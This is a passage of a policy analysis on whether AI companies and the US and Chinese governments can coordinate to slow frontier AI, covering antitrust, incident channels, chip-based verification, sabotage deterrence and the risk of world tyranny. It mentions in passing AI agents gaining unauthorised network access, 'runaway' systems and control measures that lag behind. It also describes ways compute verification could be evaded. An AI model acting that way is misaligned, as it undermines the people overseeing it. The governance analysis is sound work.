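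Lawmakers and regulators could clear up the uncertainty. In July the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would exempt some safety cooperation between AI companies from antitrust law. Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce that law, publish guidance on when a pause might be legal. He thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring companies to stop at defined thresholds. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption. A US waiver would also leave European law unchanged, and Constantin notes that the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

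Companies could do without an agreement if each set its own pace and watched the others, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. This would be legally safer than a contract but easier to abandon.

### Why can't a few leaders simply agree?

In *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026), Grace asked why coordination should be so hard when Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI poses a huge danger. They are rich, powerful and good at getting difficult things done. If the four of them decided to pause together, she thought they could probably win over the other people they needed and work out how to check on each other. She also saw no obvious reason they couldn't approach China's leader.

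The events of September support part of her argument. All four leaders endorsed some form of pacing within hours, and three of their companies were already talking, so people had thought of the idea and were willing to raise it. Yet by early December none of their public commitments included a joint limit on speed.

One explanation is that the leaders have less power than they seem to. Hassabis works for Google. Altman and Amodei need enormous sums from investors who expect growth, and could lose their jobs if they gave up a lead. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, pressure from employees and from Microsoft, its largest investor, brought him back within days. But that episode also shows how much power employees have, and in 2026 more than a thousand of them asked for the means to slow down. A leader who proposed a joint pause might find more support inside the company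 than Grace's critics expect.

Distrust between company leaders is another obstacle. Musk helped found OpenAI and later sued it, and Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Each leader may also believe their own company is the most careful, which in Tan's model is another reason to go first. Evaluators can show whether a rival is keeping a promise, but they can't easily settle whose judgement to trust.

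The leaders may also not want the agreement Grace has in mind. In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states might build it first, AI will bring great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If the answer is no, better verification would not produce a pause, though it might still slow development.

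An agreement to slow down also gives companies outside it a chance to catch up. Suppose the leaders are six months ahead of everyone else. If they stop, the others catch up in six months. If they halve their speed, it takes a year, or longer if the others slow down too. The others might, since followers often learn from the leaders' published research and released models. Open models make the lead harder to maintain, because anyone can build on them. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that others will struggle to catch up. If so, an agreement between just those two companies could gain a useful amount of time.

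Grace is therefore right that a short slowdown is more feasible than people assume. Her argument is less convincing for a long one, which would have to include newcomers and Chinese companies.

### Share sales and suspicion

Critics doubt that companies with so much to gain will restrain themselves for long. Karpf accepts that Amodei's fears are sincere but observes that they did not stop him from preparing to sell Anthropic's shares to the public. The company went ahead with the sale in November. According to Basu, its draft prospectus had described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose existential risks. Altman said OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

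Selling shares puts a company under more pressure to grow. It also makes false statements riskier, because investors can sue a public company that misleads them. Anthropic warned investors that it would have to balance safety against profit, so it will be harder for them to claim that a delay took them by surprise. The postponed training run was an early test of how investors would react, and Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day the six-week delay was announced. One day's trading proves little, though, and a year's delay would be a much harder test.

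Smaller companies have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the plans for cooperation "a cartel by another name" and accused the leading companies of using fear to write rules for everyone else. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy with rules the government was working out with the large ones. Slower development could also be profitable, because if all the leading companies trained new models less often, they would save money and could sell their existing models for longer.

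In an exchange on X in August, Amodei rejected the idea that people must choose between concentrating AI in a few companies through regulation and distributing it widely. Rules that cover only the largest developers, as the proposed FRONTIER Act's would, are less open to the charge of protecting incumbents than industry standards that six large companies meet to write, as they agreed to do under the accord. A safety agreement would be harder to use as a cartel if the companies published the standards, let smaller developers help write them, and ended any pause once a model passed its tests.

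Some critics don't want to leave restraint to the companies. In May, when the White House was considering tests before release, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called it a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin (2026), in *White House working group on AI*). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence permanently. Amodei opposes a ban, but he too wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He defends voluntary steps mainly as something companies can do while they wait for a law, because "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

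## Can the United States, China and other states reach an agreement?

An American law would leave Chinese companies free to continue developing AI, so a lasting slowdown needs some understanding between the two governments. By December 2026 they had agreed to keep talking about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had not agreed to any limits on what they build.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

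Joe Biden and Xi Jinping authorised the first official AI talks between their countries when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The talks, in Geneva the following May, went badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four attendees who said the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the American delegates were technical experts, while the Chinese delegates were political and foreign-policy officials.

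In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the two governments' talks on AI, which had begun in Geneva, ended when the US presidency changed hands two months later, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Alarm about a new model, Anthropic's Mythos, revived the talks. In spring 2026 it proved so good at breaking into computer systems that officials in both countries wanted an emergency channel. Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May to start a new dialogue, and in September they added a channel for AI incidents. The two governments announced the September agreement in nearly identical sentences, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the subject "super intelligence" and said Xi had accepted the term, but the Chinese text still uses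 "AI".

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and Trump told reporters that they would set up "joint guardrails", but no text accompanied either promise.

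| Date | What the leaders agreed | How the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Official statements |
| May 2026 | A new dialogue on AI | Official statements |
| September 2026 | Regular exchanges on risks and benefits, and an incident channel | Official statements, but no definition of an incident |
| November 2026 | Humans stay involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's interview |
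| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks to reporters, without details |

VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, points out that no written statement from the talks mentions the military understanding. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control, but that is a much more general statement.

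Bessent's words are ambiguous. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he speaks first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", which would leave out many smaller ones. A person can also be involved without deciding much. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless armies define which decisions humans must make. He added that China's army has sought to use AI to act faster than its opponents, so a strict version of the promise would limit that speed. Neither country can inspect the other's command systems to check whether it is keeping the promise.

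### What an incident channel needs

The incident channel is more concrete, but the telephone line is easier to set up than the reporting it depends on. In VOA's account of the September agreement, Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, explains that each government first needs a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents, because otherwise it has nothing to pass on.

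OpenAI, for example, took eight days to notice the Hugging Face break-in, so even if the channel had existed, the US government would have had nothing to send until 19 July. OpenAI could then have waited until 22 July under a 72-hour reporting rule like New York's, a day after it actually told the public, or until 3 August under a 15-day rule like California's. Those laws also send reports to state officials, so the federal government would need its own reporting requirement or an arrangement with the states. China already requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but an AI agent that misbehaves inside its developer's own network may not count as one.

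The governments also need a shared threshold for notifying each other of incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would owe. Experts who talked to VOA suggested different answers. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in fits Triolo's description but did too little damage to fit Chan's.

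A low threshold gives earlier warnings but also many more of them, and officials who receive a dozen trivial alerts a week may ignore a serious one. The governments could reduce this risk by sending routine reports to technical staff and reserving urgent calls for dangerous cases. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident that affects nuclear command systems.

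Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that a government could mistake an AI failure for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A quick call to explain that it was an accident could prevent that, but the other side might not believe it, because a government caught attacking would say the same thing. The caller therefore has to offer something the other side can check, such as the internet addresses the AI agents are using and a way to block them.

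That kind of detail can expose a weakness in a hospital's software before anyone has fixed it, or reveal how well a government monitors its networks. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects such information. The two sides could agree in advance that an alert will cover which systems are affected, whether the agents are still running and how to stop them, but not how the company trained the model. Each side would also have to answer when the other calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

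Xiao would start with named contact points in the relevant agencies, a smaller step than a leaders' hotline. She describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, since the people who understand frontier AI mostly work for companies and universities, while governments handle crises. A contact point is useful only if the official who answers can reach an engineer at the company involved within the hour.

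### What each government refuses

Warnings about accidents are easy to accept because they don't slow anyone down. Trump said after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes him as saying that America led by at least a year, perhaps two, and that he didn't want to "open it up". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, welcomed the dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance".

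On 19 November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). A day later, he announced the joint guardrails with Xi. The two statements are compatible if he objects to rules written by an international body and not to a deal between two presidents. But KJZZ found no information on what the guardrails would contain or when anyone would negotiate them (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

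Beijing talks more warmly about global rules, but it reacted angrily when Amodei called for a worldwide slowdown in September. A foreign ministry spokesman called his warnings about China "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times described his essay as a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China (KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026)). The complaint has some basis, because Amodei wanted the United States to stay ahead by continuing to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. If China accepted his whole plan, it would agree to slow down while it was behind and the United States worked to keep its lead.

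Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Asia Times (2026) reports that some Chinese commentators think Washington asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

The form of a limit also affects whether the leading country keeps its lead. If both countries must develop AI at the same reduced speed, the follower never catches up, but if both must stop at the same level of capability, the follower can continue until it reaches that level. An American president will therefore tend to prefer a limit on speed, and a Chinese leader a limit on capability. They could compromise, for example on a capability cap that rises over time, but they would first need a common way to measure capability.

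### Chips as leverage and as a grievance

The United States has one strong bargaining advantage, its lead in computing power. The UN's scientific panel on AI estimated in 2026 that America has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. American export controls on advanced chips, which began in 2022, help maintain this gap. In principle, Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for limits or inspections.

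The United States has used its chip export controls mainly to stay ahead, rather than as leverage for a deal. Controls work as leverage only if the other side can get them lifted by doing what is asked. If the United States would keep them whatever China did, they give China no reason to accept limits on AI. And if the controls are meant to protect the American lead, selling China more chips in exchange for a deal would give away some of that lead.

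American control of chip sales is also becoming less useful in bargaining. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, and Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few because they are trying to build their own. He thinks China's chips are many years behind. Trump said on 20 November that if America won't sell chips to the Chinese, "they'll make them themselves". Chinese companies can also get round the shortage by "distilling" American models, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. In September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use the technique.

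The controls have also strained the talks. In early September, Xiao had asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department restricted remote use of advanced chips, through which Chinese companies had rented computing power in other countries. The Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, so Bessent's department was tightening the controls while he was preparing the dialogue. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. China has leverage because it supplies minerals that chipmakers need, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire that month (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's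 best option to contain chip row*).

The meeting went ahead anyway, and both sides promised more cooperation on AI. New controls therefore don't rule out talks, but they make it harder to persuade China that an inspection has no other purpose. Chips that China makes at home also won't appear in American export records.

### How could anyone check an agreement?

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would allow a training run of more than 10²⁷ calculations without telling the other. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training, or roughly 3 × 10²¹ in 90 days. Completing 10²⁷ calculations in that time would require about 320,000 of these chips and around 450 megawatts of electricity, nearly half the output of a large nuclear reactor. With 10,000 hidden chips, the same run would take about eight years, so inspectors could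 miss thousands of chips and still catch the most important violations.

An inspectorate could count the most advanced AI chips by giving each one an identity when it leaves the factory and recording every sale, because a few factories make nearly all of them. Manufacturers' sales records and export licences already provide part of this information. Smuggling is the obvious gap, and the US government was investigating a suspected case in November 2026. Software can help to find chips that have moved. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within a 10-millisecond round trip must be within 1,000 km of it. Nvidia has developed optional software that checks location in this way. A full count would also need records from China's own chip factories, which no foreign government can inspect.

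The United States and China both have good satellites, which can spot large building sites, cooling equipment and power lines but can't show what the computers inside a data centre are doing. Inspectors would compare the number of chips in the building with the number declared. They would also look at how the chips are connected, because training a large model requires thousands of them to exchange data constantly. No agreement yet lets the two countries inspect each other's data centres.

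**Checking declared training runs.** In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this without watching every calculation:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is working on. The fingerprint is a short code that changes completely if the model does, but from which nobody can reconstruct the model.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data, the program and saved copies of the model at different stages.
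3. Inspectors pick chips at random and ask the developer to show which part of the declared run produced each fingerprint.
4. They repeat a small part of the training on a trusted computer and check that it gives the same result, within the small differences that separate machines produce.

Inspectors can detect cheating by checking a small random sample of chips. If 1% of a country's registered chips were secretly working on an undeclared model, an inspector who checked 300 registered chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was. But this works only if nobody can tamper with the fingerprints, and engineers have not yet shown that chips can resist tampering by a government with unlimited time and physical access to them.

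**Protecting whistleblowers.** A hidden training project needs staff. If 200 people know about it and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. California protects whistleblowers at frontier AI companies, and EU law covers people who report breaches of the AI Act. An international agreement could add a secure way to contact inspectors and a promise of asylum. The calculation assumes that each person decides independently, but in a police state fear affects everyone at once. No senior scientist exposed the huge Soviet biological weapons programme until 17 years after such weapons were banned.

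| Method | Already in use | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Sales records, export licences and optional location software | A register covering American and Chinese chips |
| Inspecting data centres | Satellite images and power records | Visits by a rival state's inspectors |
| Checking training runs | Evaluators inside a company, by invitation | Tamper-proof fingerprints and repeated samples |
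| Protecting whistleblowers | Some national and state laws | A protected route to an international inspectorate |

The biggest political obstacle is secrecy. Chatham House expects China to insist on it, and American companies would be no more willing to open their training to Chinese inspectors. To protect both sides' secrets, the training could be repeated in a sealed facility that both had examined beforehand and that reported only whether the results matched. Arms-control researchers have worked on similar devices for nuclear warheads, which must confirm that a warhead is real without revealing its design. Such a facility for AI is still at the research stage.

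More efficient training would also weaken the agreement over time, as it does the fixed thresholds in national laws. If the computing power needed fell to a third each year, about 12,000 chips could do after three years what 320,000 do now. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers, because the model spends much of its time producing answers in both cases. Checking a ban on enormous secret training runs looks feasible within a few years if both governments want it, but a limit on recursive self-improvement, Amodei's main worry, would be far harder to check.

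### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Some strategists think states could restrain each other without inspections. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a great power would sabotage any rival's attempt to build an AI that could dominate it, first with cyberattacks and then, if those failed, by bombing data centres. Because every state knows this, they argued, none can safely race for dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Its appeal is that it doesn't require states to trust each other.

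Critics, including researchers at RAND, doubt that the threat of sabotage would be stable. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody can say exactly when an AI project becomes intolerable, so one government may strike at what another considers ordinary research. Sabotage may also achieve little, because a company can keep copies of its models and spread its chips over many sites. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would also be an act of war.

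The idea also conflicts with the incident channel. Covert sabotage works best when it looks like an accident, so once both governments expect it, neither will readily believe the other's claim that a runaway agent in its power grid was a mistake. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people. Sabotage might stop a rival from building one first, but it would not make a country's own system safer.

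### Summits and the United Nations

A deal between only the United States and China would leave out most of the people it affected, and other governments have sought broader agreements. Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Both countries signed its declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

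After that the emphasis moved away from safety. The Paris meeting of February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and the United States refused to sign its joint statement. At the summit, Vice President JD Vance warned other countries against AI deals with "authoritarian regimes", and China's foreign ministry accused him of politicising technology (NewsDrum's *China slams Vance's 'authoritarian regimes' jibe on accessing AI*). More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summits regained wide support by asking less of governments, as the declaration was voluntary and dealt largely with access to AI and its economic benefits.

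The United Nations now has two bodies on AI, neither with a permanent mandate. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes their first results. One of the bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel, has 40 members from all regions and published its first report in July. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind. It warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence of a danger is clear. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought that would politicise the evidence.

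Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that month. In the more than 1,500 written submissions received beforehand, governments gave priority to help with building their own AI capacity, while most other groups gave priority to safety. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027. Chatham House adds that the UN works by consensus, which tends to reduce an agreement to whatever the least willing member will accept.

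These bodies can still be useful, because American and Chinese officials have good reason to distrust each other's estimates of how dangerous a model is. An assessment by scientists from both countries and 20 or 30 others is harder to dismiss as a trick. It could help settle what to measure, though it wouldn't make anyone accept a limit.

### Middle powers between two blocs

Many smaller states are joining groups led by one of the two powers. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and wants to host in Shanghai. Xi has offered to help developing countries build their own AI and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The American counterpart, Pax Silica, is a partnership to secure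 supplies of chips and critical minerals. It had 24 signatories after its June summit.

Both groups aim mainly to secure AI and the inputs needed to build it, which is what most middle powers want. These countries' worry about being cut off is reasonable, since Trump said on 20 November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, is one of the few leaders also pressing for international rules, and called their absence an "enormous risk".

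Some middle powers have more influence than they use. A Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korean companies make much of the memory in those chips, and Japan supplies essential chemicals and equipment. These countries could make their exports conditional on a register of chips, which would help with the first step of verification. But they would risk offending Washington, and China would see the condition as another restriction aimed at it unless the register also covered American data centres.

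### Is a coalition of democracies enough?

In his June essay, Amodei proposes that democracies first align their regulations, share chips among trusted partners and keep chips from adversaries. In September he added that democratic governments should then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. A small group of like-minded states can move faster than all 193 UN members, and if it controls the best chips, other states have a reason to accept its rules.

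Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that the dangers extend beyond the coalition's borders. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten everyone, and poorer countries with weak hospitals and cyber defences might suffer most. Yet these countries appear in Amodei's June essay only as possible recipients of benefits. Ryan argues that a closed group can't verify what happens outside it, and that countries will resist rules they had no part in writing. He notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty included rivals as well as friends.

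Part of his criticism applies to the existing coalition. On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The partners include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are monarchies, so the members have money, technology or location in common more than democracy. About a quarter of the world's people live in the ten countries, but without India the share would be less than a tenth.

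Ryan wants a UN process on verification to begin before the next big advance in AI, with the most exposed countries helping to set the standards. He would eventually give a broadly based body the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. That last step is what Kratsios called "a globalist scheme of control", and it has no chance while the United States takes that view. Verification has better prospects, since a coalition would need the same tools to check its own members. The clearest lesson of Ryan's argument is that the order of Amodei's steps is risky, because if the coalition spends its first years keeping chips from China, it may be harder to bring China in later.

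### How much further could they go?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. The United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to freeze the race. This matches the formal model of a moratorium, in which a race is most likely to be the only stable outcome when two rivals are almost level. McGuire still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks.

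Few Chinese experts expect a comprehensive agreement either. One, quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina, called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and preferred narrow steps, such as technical exchanges on safety tests and joint exercises for AI emergencies. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the easiest next step was for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

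Xiao is more hopeful because she starts with dangers that neither government wants, most clearly misuse by terrorists and criminals. Neither country gains anything if a terrorist group uses the other's model to make a biological weapon. Each country would want to stop this whatever the other did, so an agreement would need little enforcement. Xiao suggests that the two governments list which kinds of critical infrastructure, and which AI-enabled cyber operations against them, they would both treat as off limits. She would then have a joint technical group work on how to test models and report failures.

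Self-interest is a weaker reason for the United States and China to agree not to attack each other's power grids. Both armed forces may want that option, so each would have reason to break the promise in a war. Open models complicate even the fight against terrorism. China promotes them as a way to share AI with poorer countries, but terrorists can download them too. Asking Chinese companies to keep their strongest models closed would therefore mean asking China to give up influence as well as money.

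Self-interest could lead the two governments to cooperate much more if they came to fear their own AI systems as much as each other's. There are signs of this. In 2024 the Chinese delegation dismissed the danger of runaway AI, but in July 2026 Xi called for early-warning and emergency-response systems and said AI must always be under human control. Trump had little interest in AI talks when he took office, but changed course after Mythos. Chatham House predicted that serious cooperation would come only after a crisis. So far, a frightening model and a minor break-in have been enough to produce a dialogue and a hotline, but not a limit on AI.

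What the two countries have agreed also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the last AI channel between the United States and China did not continue after the president who opened it left office.

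## Could coordination be dangerous or unnecessary?

An AI agreement that outlasted Trump and Xi would need permanent institutions with the power to inspect data centres and shut them down. Some people fear those institutions more than they fear AI, and others think the world can manage without them.

### Powers strong enough to stop everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are helpful, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey because they require plutonium or enriched uranium, which few people can make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery.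 If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city regardless of the consequences, there would be about 8,000 such people today.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, some capability will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and nothing can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false.

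If Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is true, he argues, general safety would require both near-perfect policing and a way to make every state cooperate. He illustrates such policing with a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world income. He also doubts that states could wait for the danger to appear before building such a system, since that would take years.

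Bostrom acknowledges that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, no rival state would be left to show a better way. He also warns that even a surveillance system its builders kept switched off would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for whoever came to power next. He therefore treats the hypothesis as one reason to create these powers and does not say whether it outweighs the reasons against.

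AI may not require such extreme surveillance. Bostrom uses a race to superintelligence as an example of a different danger, in which a few powerful actors have strong incentives to be reckless. Controlling that race means monitoring a few companies and states, not the whole population. But if the computing power needed fell to a third each year, a training run that takes 320,000 chips today would, ten years from now, take only five or six.

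That trend may well stop sooner, but it shows why it matters how long a limit lasts. For a few years, inspectors could enforce a cap on the largest training runs by visiting a small number of buildings. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* calls a worldwide ban "the only solution". If such a ban were permanent, inspectors might eventually have to search ordinary offices and homes.

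### Could a world tyranny become permanent?

The economist Bryan Caplan, a critic of voters' judgement, thinks uniting against threats to humanity could be worse than the threats. In a chapter he quotes on Econlib (2008), he estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate rises to 25% if the number of independent countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1% if the number doesn't fall.

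In an earlier Econlib post (2005), he argues that a totalitarian state survives its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it. While free countries exist, the state must let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. A world government would not face this choice, because there would be no other countries to fall behind. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that nobody could escape its policies by moving abroad.

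Caplan admits his numbers are guesses, and says he has never lost sleep over the danger. His estimates also concern world government, which is very different from an agency that counts chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear plants for more than 60 years and still can't enter a country without its consent. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem, points out that a permanent tyranny would need several unlikely steps, starting with control over much of the world.

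Some proposals would make that step easier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) mentions plans to concentrate advanced AI research in an international monopoly, like the one the Baruch Plan proposed for atomic energy. Whoever captured the monopoly would control the world's most powerful AI, so Caplan's warning applies much more to it than to an inspectorate.

Repression might also create the people it is supposed to stop. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, takes his example from Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which Red Guards kill a scientist's father and she later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel can't show how often this happens. Bostrom's reasoning also suggests that a few more would-be destroyers would add little to the risk. He estimates that halving their number might cut the danger by only 5% or 10%,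 because one may be enough.

The fear of tyranny doesn't clearly favour leaving AI alone, though. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that the country or company in the lead could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance. A race could end in the world government that Caplan fears, without anyone having agreed to it. In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), the libertarian philosopher Huemer concedes that existential risk provides a hard-to-answer argument for a "pretty intrusive state".

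### Who may decide for people who have no vote?

A deal between the United States and China would also affect the people who live elsewhere, about four-fifths of the world's population. Many political philosophers think that everyone affected by a decision should have some say in it. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes governments in poorer countries watching, without taking part, as American companies signed the White House Accord. One specialist in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, called these countries "incredibly vulnerable" to the concentration of AI resources in richer ones.

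Countries that have no vote on a treaty also have no say when a company trains a more dangerous model. Without an agreement, a handful of companies and two governments decide how much risk everyone bears. The lack of a vote is therefore a reason to include more people in these decisions, and it is as much an objection to an unregulated race as to a treaty.

People also disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. *Democratising Risk* argues that many researchers define existential risk as the loss of an enormously valuable future, a definition that reflects ethical views most people don't share. An agency run by people with those views might impose heavy burdens on people today for the sake of distant generations. A narrow mandate would help. Bostrom's argument, for example, supports stopping only acts that a very large majority condemns, and few people, whatever their ethical views, want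 AI to cause mass deaths.

The Montreal Protocol shows one way to share decisions between rich and poor countries. Its members can tighten limits on chemicals by a two-thirds vote, which must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. An AI agreement could use the same rule, although the United States and China would probably insist on vetoes.

### Do emergency powers end?

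A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless somebody renews it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) suggests such clauses for decision-making authority that people hand to AI systems, and they could also limit the authorities that regulate AI.

Expiry dates in laws and treaties have a mixed record. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and the other two lapsed only in 2020. Among treaties, New START expired, but the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which originally ran for 25 years, extended it indefinitely in 1995.

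Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and every extension after the first needs a larger majority, 60% of all members. A similar rule for limits on AI would keep a limit in place only while it had broad support, but a minority could end it by blocking its renewal while the danger remained.

### Can societies adapt instead?

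In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write that the debate concentrates too much on controlling the technology. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but to transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. They want to reform institutions, and to make resilience central to managing the risks because they consider it the most neglected defence. RAND (2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover.

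The view grew out of *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They counted electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so they did not use the word to mean unimportant.

A later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, sets out the case against strict controls. It calls a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it does the following:

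- restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened
- burdens companies for what other people might do with their products
- bypasses the normal process of making laws

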